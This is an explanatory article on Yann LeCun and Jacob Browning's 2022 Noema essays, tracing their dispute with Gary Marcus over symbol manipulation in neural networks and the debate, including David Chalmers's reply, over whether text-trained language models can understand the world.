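# Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning's 2022 Noema essays on language and symbols

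## The two essays and the dispute they joined

In the summer of 2022, the magazine Noema published two essays on artificial intelligence by Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning. LeCun was then chief AI scientist at Meta and a professor at New York University (NYU). He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. He has since left Meta, and *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) lists him as executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. Browning was a philosopher with a postdoctoral position in NYU's computer science department.

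Browning and LeCun's first essay, *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, came out on 16 June 2022. It argues that neural networks can learn symbol manipulation, the application of strict rules to discrete tokens as in algebra or logic, and that engineers need not build in a separate module for it. The second, *AI and the limits of language*, followed on 23 August, according to Noema's *Jacob Browning* page. It argues that a system trained on text alone will never understand the world as people do, because much of what people know never takes the form of language.

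The June essay is optimistic about deep learning as a method, whatever the data, while the August essay is pessimistic about what the method can learn from written language alone. The August essay can look like a change of heart, but it leaves open what deep learning might achieve with video or a body. LeCun and Browning had also already written in June that nobody could build human-like intelligence "just by scaling up", and had named training on more than text as one way forward.

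### Rules and weights

AI research began with symbolic AI, in which people write the symbols and rules by hand and a computer applies them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur who has defended symbol manipulation for decades, gives an example from algebra in his 2022 Nautilus article, *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. Given x = y + 2 and y = 12, a program binds the value 12 to the variable y, adds 2 and gets 14. The procedure works for any number, including numbers the program has never been given, and Marcus values this generality. Symbol manipulation also requires exactness. Browning and LeCun point out that (3−2)−1 and 3−(2−1) contain the same symbols but have different values, 0 and 2.

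Nearly all ordinary software works like this. Early AI researchers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky hoped to extend the method to knowledge in general by combining stored facts with rules for deriving new ones. This was fairly easy for arithmetic and logic, but in other areas someone had to turn human expertise into explicit rules, which was slow and expensive and often failed outright. For example, a rule that a chair must have four legs and a back excludes beanbags and office chairs on a central column, and every exception requires another rule. Researchers call this difficulty the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck".

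A neural network is a large collection of simple equations whose adjustable numbers, called weights, determine its output for each input. To train one to recognise chairs, engineers feed it photographs, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and shift every weight slightly to reduce the error. Each weight w becomes w − η·∂E/∂w, where η is a small step size and ∂E/∂w is the slope of the error E as w changes. After many such steps, the photographs of chairs lie close together in the network's internal space, and a new object counts as a chair if it lands near them, so nobody has to define a chair. Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers.

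The technical part of the dispute over symbols concerns the slope in that formula. Training of this kind needs differentiable functions, meaning that a tiny change in a weight produces a tiny, calculable change in the error. A strict rule either applies or does not, so it has no slope to follow. Browning and LeCun therefore treat a hand-built symbolic module as incompatible with deep learning, which Marcus disputes. Browning and LeCun concede that a network gives an approximate answer, while someone solving an equation usually wants the exact one.

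Another of Marcus's examples is spell-checking, where both methods can be used. The older approach was to write rules about how people mistype, for instance by doubling a letter or swapping two neighbours, so that "the" becomes "teh". With enough data, a company can skip the rules and look at how its users correct themselves. Many who search for "teh book", for example, search for "the book" a moment later. Marcus prefers hybrid systems, which use neural networks and symbol manipulation together, and he notes that real spell checkers tend to be hybrids. Google can turn "cleopxjqco" into "Cleopatra", though hardly any users will have made and corrected that error.

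Until the late 2010s, the usual complaint about neural networks was that they needed too much labelled data. People had to assign a category to each picture in ImageNet, the photograph collection on which deep learning had its breakthrough in 2012. Self-supervised learning removes most of that work. Engineers hide part of the data and train the network to fill it in, using the hidden part as the correct answer.

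Large language models apply this to text. If a passage begins "She poured the tea into the" and the next word is "cup", the network gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, though in practice the units are often fragments of words. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to "cup", so it is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.1 and about 0.7 once training has raised it to 0.5. Repeating this adjustment over hundreds of billions of words produces a system that can continue almost any text. The training can also produce more than fluency, because the most likely continuation of a logic puzzle is often its solution. The second essay is about how much more than fluency it can produce.

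### Marcus's "wall"

Marcus's article appeared on 10 March 2022, and the first essay is plainly a response to it. Marcus opened with Hinton's failed 2016 forecast that deep learning would outdo radiologists within five years. Hinton had told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, but six years later, Marcus wrote, not one had lost a job to deep learning. He argued that deep learning suits tasks where rough results will do, and that it fails on cases unlike its training data. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had given OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absent-mindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks the mixture and dies.

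Much of the article concerns scaling. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had reported that language models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained on more data. Marcus objected that the models were improving at predicting words, which need not amount to comprehension. He also argued that the "scaling laws" were observed trends and might stop holding, as other trends in computing have. He cited research at Google and its sister company DeepMind in which larger models became more fluent but barely improved in truthfulness or common sense.

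Marcus also cited the 2021 NetHack Challenge, in which programs competed at an old dungeon game whose layout changes every time someone plays it. A purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entry by a score of three to one. Marcus suspected that the changing dungeon was the reason, since a player cannot memorise it and has to reason about objects and their relations. His explanation is plausible, but it rests on one result in one game. His examples of systems that combined the two approaches were stronger. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, combined neural networks with a symbolic search through possible moves, and Marcus argued that neither part would have sufficed alone.

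The title of Marcus's essay was a stronger claim than the one he made in the text. He wrote that deep learning "may already be running into scaling limits", and he wanted to keep it as one component among several. In a later interview with Communications of the ACM, he described the essay as an argument that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence. Browning and LeCun took him to mean that deep learning could make no further progress, a much easier claim to refute.

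LeCun had a personal stake in the dispute. Marcus blamed Hinton most for driving symbols out of AI research, but he also singled out a Nature review article by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, which he said ended with "a direct attack on symbol manipulation".

### The systems in view

Both essays predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. LeCun and Browning were judging an earlier generation of systems, including GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM, which all learned from text. GPT-3 came out in 2020. LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) was a Google model that the public could not use. PaLM, which Google announced in April 2022, was much larger and was notable at the time for explaining jokes and working through word problems step by step.

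The other two systems that Browning and LeCun named went beyond text. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, also from April 2022, produced images from written descriptions. DeepMind's Gato, from May, was a single network that could play video games, caption pictures and stack blocks with a robot arm. Browning and LeCun counted this run of releases as evidence that deep learning was still improving, but they also acknowledged its failures. When asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, DALL-E might draw a pink beagle or put the harness on the squirrel.

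Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed LeCun's own plan for AI in February, two weeks before Marcus's article. The full position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022), is dated 27 June. In it, LeCun observes that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems remain less reliable after enormous amounts of training. He argues that this is because people have a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of their own actions. He proposes a machine with six modules, for perception, prediction, memory, action, the scoring of discomfort, and overall control. It would learn its world model largely by watching video, and would predict only an abstract summary of what comes next, which might include the other cars at a junction but not the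 leaves on the trees beside it. It would reason by searching for the actions predicted to lead to the least discomfort. Every module is differentiable and none is a hand-built symbol manipulator, though LeCun leaves open whether such a search can cover every kind of human reasoning. The paper is a proposal with no experiments, and he expected the work to take many years.

### LaMDA and the second essay

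A more public event prompted the second essay. On 11 June 2022 the Washington Post published Tiku (2022), *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life*, about Blake Lemoine, who had exchanged thousands of messages with LaMDA. He told the Post that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a child of seven or nine who happened to know physics (Prater, 2022, *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*). Lemoine had concluded that LaMDA was a person, and said he had done so as a priest, not as a scientist (Bloomberg, 2022). Google replied that its ethicists and engineers had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support him. The company put him on leave for breaching confidentiality and dismissed him in July, calling his claims "wholly unfounded" (CNN, 2022).

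Few specialists sided with Lemoine. Marcus, who disagreed with him, compared such systems to Scrabble players who score points with foreign words they don't understand, in a passage that Popular Science's *Unpacking Google’s ‘sentient’ AI controversy* quotes. Browning and LeCun begin with the affair but soon turn from personhood to the wider disagreement that interests them, over how a system could pass so many tests of common sense and still produce blatant nonsense. They trace the problem to language itself, which in their view carries only a small part of human knowledge.

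Marcus answered the first essay in *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, which Noema published on 11 August, according to its *Gary Marcus* page. This was eight weeks after the first essay and twelve days before the second, so Marcus deals only with symbol manipulation. He claims that LeCun had in effect joined the hybrid camp. Browning and LeCun do not mention Marcus in the second essay, so it is not a reply to him. By Marcus's account, LeCun never replied in detail and only passed on a short response by Browning on Twitter.

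The two camps largely agreed on the second essay, published in August. Marcus had rejected the June essay, but later in 2022, in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, he wrote that Browning and LeCun "make a strong case" that language alone is not enough. He complained about credit, writing that he had been arguing much the same since at least 2020 and that LeCun had attacked him for it. The defenders of text-only training therefore had to come from outside the two camps.

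After Microsoft and Google had added chatbots to their search engines, Browning and LeCun published a third Noema essay, *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, on 7 March 2023. They argue that chatbots loosely conform to the norms of human conversation, but that the norms do not bind them because they have no reputation to lose and feel no shame.

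## Whether symbol manipulation must be built in

The June essay opens with a history of problems that critics had thought were permanent. Browning and LeCun recall that neural networks in the 1960s could not solve non-linear functions. Backpropagation, a method of working out each weight's share of the error layer by layer, removed that limit in the 1980s. Training then proved difficult, and once researchers had made it more reliable, they ran short of data and computing power. Browning and LeCun treat symbolic reasoning as the latest of these problems. They ask whether people have to build it into a machine or a network can learn it.

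### Exact rules and gradual learning

LeCun and Browning begin by granting that manipulating symbols requires exactness. In their subtraction example, (3−2)−1 equals 0 but 3−(2−1) equals 2, and only the order of the steps differs. A vague idea of a chair is still useful, but 1.9 is a wrong answer to the second problem.

Networks learn by small adjustments, and a strict rule can stop them from learning. Suppose an engineer places this rule in the middle of a network: output 1 if the incoming score is above 0.5, and otherwise output 0. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the output at 0, so the slope there is zero. Backpropagation finds the slope for an earlier weight by multiplying the slopes of all the steps between that weight and the error, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. The update w − η·∂E/∂w then leaves w unchanged, and everything upstream of the rule stops learning.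 This is the incompatibility that Browning and LeCun had in mind.

Engineers have a way round this, which LeCun described in a September 2022 ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. The number of mistakes a classifier makes does not change until some example flips from right to wrong, so researchers minimise a smooth substitute for it. Logic tensor networks, which appear in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025), do something similar for logic by giving each statement a truth value anywhere between 0 and 1. If a designer treats "and" as multiplication, statements with values of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to give 0.72, and a small change in either value makes a small change in the result.

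Marcus was therefore right to object, in his August reply, that symbols do not rule out differentiation. But the trick gives up the exact answers that made symbols attractive, producing values such as 0.72 instead. In their survey *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (2026), the Edinburgh computer scientist Vaishak Belle and Marcus concede that a network trained to respect a rule may still break it.

Browning and LeCun propose leaving out the built-in module for symbol manipulation. They argue that a network can learn the skill as one more pattern to complete, given enough examples of people using symbols correctly. As evidence, they cite GPT-3 and LaMDA, which already showed some arithmetic, logic and common sense, though not reliably.

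### Hurdles and walls

The two sides interpret this unreliability differently. DALL-E could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher wearing glasses and a tropical shirt, because every property belonged to the same figure. It failed with the beagle, the harness and the squirrel, where it had to assign different properties to different things. Browning and LeCun see this as a half-learned skill. If symbolic reasoning comes in degrees, such systems have some of it and their successors will have more, so the failures are "hurdles". They attribute to Marcus the view that a system with no symbols or rules inside it only imitates reasoning. On that view, further training improves the imitation but brings the system no closer to reasoning, so the same failures look like "walls".

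LeCun and Browning close by noting that people had predicted the failure of deep learning before and that "it didn't pay to bet against it". Marcus called this a weak induction, since start-up valuations had also kept rising until they stopped. He expected trouble because networks do badly when new cases differ from their training data. His example was Minerva, then Google's newest mathematics model, which scored 50% on a hard high-school examination but struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

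The blogger Scott Alexander made the optimists' case in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), pointing out that later models had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. Marcus answered that the odds of a right answer had gone up but the underlying problem remained. His caution was fair, because past success is poor evidence when nobody knows what produced it. But the prediction that models would keep fixing such flaws has held up better than his scepticism. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* notes that by 2026 AI was making progress on long-standing mathematical problems.

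### Where human symbols come from

Browning and LeCun trace this dispute to an older one in psychology. Nativists hold that people are born with much of their understanding of the world, and Marcus's version includes an innate capacity to manipulate symbols. On his view, words and numerals come later and derive from that capacity. It would also explain several other abilities, including following rules, reasoning about causes and recognising an object as the one seen a minute ago. Browning and LeCun find the account attractive but say explanations of how such a capacity evolved have been controversial.

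Empiricism holds that intelligent behaviour came before symbols. An animal survives by recognising prey, predicting its movements and responding skilfully, none of which requires symbols. Empiricists think human ancestors developed symbols gradually over the last two million years, as they came to depend on cooperation, childhood and adolescence grew longer, and work such as making tools and tending fires called for more precise skills. Symbols here include words, maps, rituals and even social roles. People first use them with one another, and silent calculation is an inner version of this public practice.

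On this view, most thinking consists of imagining situations and predicting how they will turn out. LeCun and Browning therefore argue that an added symbolic module would force all thinking through an unnecessary "bottleneck" and might cut off solutions that no programmer would have thought of. They expect more from better world models, a larger working memory and training on several kinds of data. They write that people "should go with what works" and do not ask anyone to abandon hybrid research, but they add that researchers had been trying hybrids since the 1980s, often with much worse results than neural networks.

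Marcus replied that LeCun and Browning had ignored the evidence from infants, which the June essay never mentions. In the best-known experiment from his laboratory, published in 1999, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to strings of syllables that shared a pattern, such as "ga ti ga" and "li na li". They then heard new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in a different one ("wo fe fe"). Most infants looked longer towards the source of the unfamiliar pattern. Since every syllable in the test was new, they must have learned something more abstract than the sounds. Marcus takes it to be a rule with variables, ABA, in which any syllable can stand for A. He also cites bees that work out the sun's direction in lighting conditions they have never experienced.

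These results are a problem for a theory in which symbols arrive with toolmaking and a long adolescence. They don't prove nativism, because noticing that a syllable repeats is much simpler than algebra, and seven months is enough time to learn something. Marcus wrote in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that the experiments "surely do not guarantee" innateness, but that they challenge any theory of learning that needs a great deal of experience. That challenge is especially strong for language models, since GPT-3 was trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

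### Built-in structure

Marcus's other argument in the book was that some kinds of network cannot learn certain rules. He illustrates this with a 1998 experiment, which he described to Hoffmann in *‘Not on the Best Path’*. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. It could copy some new even numbers, but it failed systematically on odd ones. Every even number in binary ends in 0 (6 is 110), so the network was never trained to output a 1 in the last place. Given 7 (111), such a network tends to output 110. A person who had seen 2 copied as 2 and 6 as 6 would expect 7 to be copied as 7. Marcus describes this as the difference between approximating a function and learning it.

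The failure depends on how the network is wired. If it used the same weights for every digit position, it would learn from the other positions that a 1 stays a 1, and it would copy odd numbers too. LeCun's best-known invention, the convolutional network, shares weights across an image, so it can recognise a shape in one corner after learning it in another. Hi-Network's *AI critic Gary Marcus* (2022) reproduces an October 2022 interview in which Marcus called it "the great irony" that LeCun, who Marcus thought wanted everything to be learned, had made his name with a built-in constraint.

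LeCun accepts that learning needs a starting point. He told ZDNET that he wants to learn everything, "but you have to have the right prior", meaning the assumptions built into a system before it sees any data. He added that evolution has hard-wired a nine-month-old's desire to stand up, but the child has to learn how. His own proposed architecture has a fixed module for measuring discomfort. Marcus asks why someone who accepts this much should reject built-in symbols, given that a newborn ibex can already clamber down a mountainside. The June essay's only answer is the bottleneck argument, for which Browning and LeCun give no evidence.

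But convolution contains no symbols, so it supports only the general claim that built-in structure can help. Better evidence for symbols came later, from systems that pair a neural network with a symbolic program. One such system, by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao, uses a network to recognise objects in a scene and a symbolic program to answer questions about them, such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao told Scientific American that a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

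In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), Marcus reports a comparable result from Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack one piece at a time and may never put a larger piece on a smaller one. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, against 34% for the best neural robot-control model. It also solved 78% of trials with four blocks, although its training had not included that version. The neural models never completed it. Marcus acknowledges that the system was purpose-built. Both experiments suit hybrids because a designer can list the relevant objects and relations beforehand. They show that symbols help when someone already knows which symbols to use, which is also when older symbolic AI did well.

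### What counts as a hybrid

Marcus's main complaint was that Browning and LeCun had confused how a system acquires an ability, which is a question about development, with how it works afterwards, which is a question about computation. He argued that a machine that uses both neural networks and symbols is a hybrid by "any reasonable standard", whether it learned the symbols or had them built in.

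He then divided systems into three classes. Some, such as programming languages, have symbol manipulation "fully installed at the factory". Others start without it but can acquire it, given the right data. The rest can never acquire the full machinery, however much training they get. Marcus put the deep learning of 2022 in this last class, with some caveats, while Browning and LeCun think it can learn symbol manipulation. This is a factual disagreement, and experiments can bear on it. The two sides also disagree about the facts of human learning, though less than the labels suggest. Marcus thinks people are born either with symbol manipulation or with something not yet discovered that lets them learn it. LeCun's "right prior" might be that undiscovered thing. In *Cognizant Machines* (2022), Noema's editor, Gardels, also concluded that the two sides still differed over how symbolic reasoning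 arises.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "hybrid" means. If a network with no added module did algebra flawlessly on numbers of any length, Browning and LeCun would count it as a success for deep learning, and Marcus could call it a learned hybrid, even if they agreed on everything the machine does and how it was made. Marcus's usage makes it hard to see how any success of deep learning with symbols could count against hybrids.

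An older distinction of his makes the word more precise. *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) calls networks "implementational" if their parts correspond to variables and operations, and "eliminative" if they do without them. He had argued in the 2001 book that the models which captured the facts of human language were implementational. Because the distinction depends on a network's parts, researchers can look inside a successful network and see which kind it is. Browning and LeCun are less interested in this because, in their account, deep learning aims at the right behaviour with symbols in the world, whatever goes on inside the machine.

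The same ambiguity affects Marcus's claim that LeCun had changed sides. LeCun and Browning wrote in the June essay that "everyone working in DL agrees that symbolic manipulation is a necessary feature" of human-like AI, which Marcus called a "monumental concession". In 2015 LeCun, Bengio and Hinton had called for new methods that would replace "rule-based manipulation of symbolic expressions" with calculations on large vectors. That same year Hinton compared symbols to the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists once wrongly thought carried light. Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist whose views are often closer to LeCun's, also saw some change in LeCun's position and doubted that "everyone" agreed in 2022, let alone a decade earlier.

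"Everyone" was an overstatement. Still, LeCun could want machines to do algebra using vectors and no hand-written rules. Weeks after Marcus announced the concession, LeCun told ZDNET that adding symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks was a misdirected idea. He did not know how to do it, and he suggested that his own architecture might achieve the same thing "without explicit symbol manipulation". In 2025 he was still describing neurosymbolic approaches as "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, according to Scientific American. Apart from the short Twitter response by Browning that LeCun shared, the ZDNET interview seems to be the closest either of them came to answering Marcus.

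### The disputed sentences

Marcus also accused Browning and LeCun of misrepresenting him, and on most counts the texts support him. They wrote that he thought deep learning "incapable of further progress", when he had called it the wrong tool for certain jobs, such as reasoning. They also wrote that, for him, "if you don't have symbolic manipulation at the start, you'll never have it". In his 2001 book, he had considered whether people might learn it and made the much weaker claim that this was unlikely.

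LeCun and Browning's account of hybrids was also too narrow. They defined a hybrid as a model with a "non-differentiable symbolic manipulator", which excludes systems with graded truth values. They described Marcus as "simply combining the two" by putting a hard-coded module on top of a network. He replied that nobody in the field thinks the job is so simple, and that researchers also extract rules from networks, translate rules into networks and redesign the networks themselves. Their description had some basis, though, because he had assigned perception to deep learning and abstract reasoning to symbols in his 2018 Nautilus article.

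Browning and LeCun have a better case for their claim that Marcus "broadly assumes symbolic reasoning is all-or-nothing". He answered with MYCIN, a purely symbolic medical program from the 1970s that reasoned with quantities. But they meant that, for Marcus, a system either has symbolic reasoning or lacks it, not that symbolic programs can't handle quantities. In the same passage he says flatly that DALL-E "doesn't reason with symbols", which supports their reading. His three classes are less strict, since he writes there of "full" and "reliable" machinery, which a system might have in part.

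Marcus made a similar mistake himself. He complained that Browning and LeCun equate symbols with things people acquire late in life, and quoted a list that starts with maps and ends with social roles. The original list starts with words, which children begin to learn in infancy. He also joined the list to part of the next sentence, about adolescence, so the quotation fits his complaint better than the original does.

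### Code interpreters and harnesses

In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) claimed vindication because OpenAI's o3 and similar models now use a code interpreter. The model writes a short Python program, a computer runs it, and the result comes back to the model as text. To multiply two twenty-digit numbers, the model only has to write the instruction. In 2018 Hinton had compared hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine when one could build an electric car, and had said that recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus wrote that companies were now putting programs inside, and he cited the AI researcher François Chollet, who had said that combining a model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic by "universally accepted definitions".

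As evidence, Marcus cited a graph from the launch of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. It showed that extra training brought diminishing returns on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, while access to tools raised the score dramatically. He also cited researchers at Apple, who had found that language models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with eight rings when they could not use code. Another group then got much better results by having models such as o3 write programs to solve the puzzle.

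In April 2026 Marcus extended the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose source code had leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described a 3,167-line file at its centre, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". The file is part of the agent's harness, the ordinary software around a model that supplies it with information and runs its tools. He concluded that Claude Code's quality came from this design and not from scaling. Later that year he wrote on X that he did not see the companies' use of harnesses as any kind of failure.

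The results with code interpreters do support him. Models do better at exact tasks when they can hand them to a symbolic program that was not produced by training. The results also weaken Browning and LeCun's point about incompatibility, because training doesn't require a gradient through the interpreter if the model reads its output as text.

The argument from Claude Code is much weaker. The leaked file shows that the harness contains many rules, but not that the rules explain how well the agent works. Testing that would require running the same model with a simpler harness, or a weaker model with the same harness. In 2022 Browning and LeCun had already dismissed as "semantics" the question of whether the code needed to run a network makes it a hybrid. Rules that pass messages are close to that case, whereas an interpreter does part of the reasoning. Even Marcus is less certain in his academic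 work. In a footnote, Belle and Marcus call it a point of debate whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a logical formula can be true.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for his work on learning by trial and error, has argued since 2019 that methods relying on data and computing power keep beating those built on human insight. He told Nature in 2025 that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake". His view is hard to reconcile with the gains from code interpreters, or with Stockfish, the strongest chess program, which pairs a neural network with a symbolic tree of moves.

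The June essay offers a better reply. In its empiricist account, symbols begin as tools in the outside world that people learn to use. A model that has learned to write Python from examples, and then uses the program's output, is more like a student with a calculator than a mind with an innate symbol system. Marcus writes that companies are building this capacity in "rather than learning it", but that is true only of the interpreter. The model had to learn to write the programs, and Marcus himself complains that it writes them less well when a problem is unlike its training examples. He also doubts that attaching interpreters to language models will be enough for human-level AI. Code interpreters support his advice to engineers to use both neural networks and symbol manipulation. They don't show whether a network can learn exact rules for itself, which has to be tested with the interpreter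 switched off.

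## Whether text alone can teach understanding

A network could learn every rule of algebra from examples and still have no idea what rain is. In their August essay, Browning and LeCun turn to this other kind of knowledge, and argue that written language can never supply enough of it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Much of what people know is not linguistic.
2. Every representational schema, meaning a format for information such as sentences, pictures or trained skill, expresses some things easily and loses others.
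3. Sentences convey little by themselves. People understand them by drawing on a shared knowledge of the world that is not itself linguistic.
4. A model trained only on text gains some real understanding, but it is shallow.
5. So no such model will ever understand the world as people do, however long its training lasts.

### From "leaves much out" to "never"

The essay argues against the old philosophical view that knowing something means having the right sentence and seeing how it connects to other true sentences. On that view, an encyclopedia could hold everything there is to know. Browning and LeCun counter that IKEA's assembly instructions are drawings without words, that visitors find their way around New York by following coloured lines on a map, and that crows, octopuses and apes are intelligent without language.

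Their best illustration of the second step is music. A score, a recording and the ability to play the piece all contain information about the same music, but someone who has one may lack the others. Language is poor at conveying irregular shapes, brushwork or the movements needed to surf a wave, but it can express "Either Picasso or Twombly", which no picture can show.

The third step in the argument is that readers have to add knowledge of their own to understand a text. In "the box was in the pen", the pen is presumably a playpen, but only someone who knows the sizes of boxes and pens can tell. Browning and LeCun also cite research suggesting that knowing about a topic helps schoolchildren understand a passage more than general reading strategies do.

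Unlike many critics of language models, LeCun and Browning accept that a model has to learn to solve some puzzles to predict text well, and they call the result "genuine understanding". They compare this understanding to that of students who have picked up their professor's jargon but don't know what they are talking about. The systems of 2022 could explain long division without being able to do it, or explain which words are offensive and then use them.

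High test scores can hide this shallowness. *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2023) describes a test in which a model reads an argument and chooses which of two statements fits it. An early language model called BERT did almost as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" gave away the answers. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did little better than guessing.

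These four steps make a good case that language leaves much out, but they do not justify the word "never". For that, Browning and LeCun would also have to show that a model cannot combine billions of sentences to recover what a single sentence leaves out, and that without the missing part, its grasp of everything else must stay shallow.

LeCun and Browning mostly assert the first claim, writing that language is "just the wrong kind of thing." Their own account of language models also counts against it. They explain that a model pieces together the background to a sentence from the text around it, so the ambiguity of one sentence about a pen is poor evidence about what a model can learn from a whole library. Surfing is a better example, since nobody becomes a surfer through descriptions alone, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that a text-trained model will lack certain skills and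 experiences.

To support the second claim, LeCun and Browning argue that non-linguistic understanding is older than language and is "the ground that makes language useful". This is a plausible account of how people came to use language, but it doesn't follow that a machine must come to use it the same way.

Some of the essay's other evidence was about the language models of the time. Browning and LeCun wrote that these models had a memory of "roughly a paragraph", which was too low even then, as GPT-3 could take in around 1,500 words. Their example of long division is also odd, because it needs no eyes or hands. In June they had treated unreliable arithmetic as a problem that further training would fix.

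Apart from that slip, the essays are consistent with each other. In June, Browning and LeCun argued that symbols grew out of practical skill, and in August they argued that language still depends on it. A child learns about objects and people first and attaches words to them later, while a language model gets only the words. They add that neural networks are especially good at learning the fine patterns in movement and imitation, so only the data need to change.

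### A thinker without senses

The most careful reply came from David Chalmers, an NYU philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. He gave it as his presidential address to a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in January 2023 and published it as Chalmers (2024), *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* He quotes the essay's line that the knowledge of language models "begins and ends with more words", along with similar statements by other researchers. He finds in them a common argument that language models have no genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses, which they lack.

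Chalmers challenges the second premise. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything or even form a mental image. The idea goes back to the eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna, who argued that a man created floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, would still know that he existed. Chalmers begins by imagining a being that thinks only about arithmetic and that proves there are infinitely many primes. He finds no contradiction in this, so he looks for some hidden fact about thought that would make such a being impossible.

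One candidate is the theory that every concept is partly made of sensory experience. Chalmers finds this plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". He draws the same conclusion about theories that tie thought to the body, action or the environment. In each case there is good reason to believe that some thinking depends on these things, but not that all of it does.

A language model has an advantage over the pure thinker because it receives and produces text. Chalmers therefore adds a second imaginary being, the "pure thinker/talker", which understands and uses language but has no other contact with the world. If it reads that Obama comes from Hawaii and was president from 2009, it can begin to think about Obama himself. Many people know of Obama only through the news and can still think about him.

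Text is connected to the world through the people who write it. Obama did things and people wrote about them, so he is part of the reason the word "Obama" appears in their writing. Chalmers argues that a community of speakers links a word to the thing it refers to, and that the same may be true for a language model. Browning and LeCun write that the models have no "abiding world", but on Chalmers's account they have one indirectly, through what people have written.

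Chalmers concedes that the thinker/talker could not fully grasp "red". It would be like Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. It could use the word correctly and answer questions about it without knowing what red looks like. Chalmers says much the same of walking and dancing, and arguably of space, and grants that a being without senses would not really know how to ride a bicycle.

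These concessions cover much of what Browning and LeCun wanted. They had also never claimed that language models lack all genuine thought, so Chalmers refutes a stronger view than theirs. The two sides still disagree about which subjects a lack of senses affects. Browning and LeCun think the common sense of a model without senses is "always skin-deep", whatever the subject. Chalmers thinks the lack limits understanding of sensory and bodily matters, but not of mathematics, logic and much of science. His argument is stronger here, because the essay gives no reason why never having seen red should make anyone worse at reasoning about primes. But he shows at most that a thinker/talker is possible, not that predicting words produces one, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that language models can think.

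Chalmers also notes that when OpenAI tested GPT-4 on law-school and other examinations, a text-only version usually scored about the same as one that also handled images. He cites experiments in which text-trained models arranged colours much as multimodal models did. He predicts that a powerful text model would match a multimodal one if it received all the image data as text. Browning and LeCun could accept this prediction and keep their argument, which is about language. A photograph written out as a long string of numbers is text only in a technical sense, since it keeps the shapes and shades that a description in English would lose.

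Another Noema essay, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas's *The Model Is The Message*, addresses more directly whether a model can recover the missing background. It appeared in July 2022, before Browning and LeCun's second essay, so it is not a reply to that essay. Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that people's use of language "embeds much of the relevant real-world information". Writers rarely explain that bowling balls are hard and heavy or that suitcases have limited room, but both facts affect what they write. Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, was among those who had evaluated Lemoine's claims about LaMDA.

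Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also imagine a man who has spent his life on shore and then drowns in a lake. He learns something terrible about water that the people watching do not know, yet it would be strange to say that they don't understand water. They ask whether an AI might be "on the shore" in the same way. The comparison is slightly generous to the AI, because people on the shore have at least drunk water and been rained on. But it makes "understanding" a matter of degree, which fits Browning and LeCun's distinction between shallow and deep understanding better than their word "never". Bratton and Agüera y Arcas also expected models that combine text with video and robot movement to do better still, so they agree with Browning and LeCun on what engineers should try next.

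### The debate of March 2023

LeCun and Browning defended their view on 24 March 2023, in a debate that the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced as *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Brenden Lake, an NYU psychologist, joined them in answering yes. Chalmers answered no, as did Ellie Pavlick, a computer scientist at Brown University and Google, and Gary Lupyan of the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

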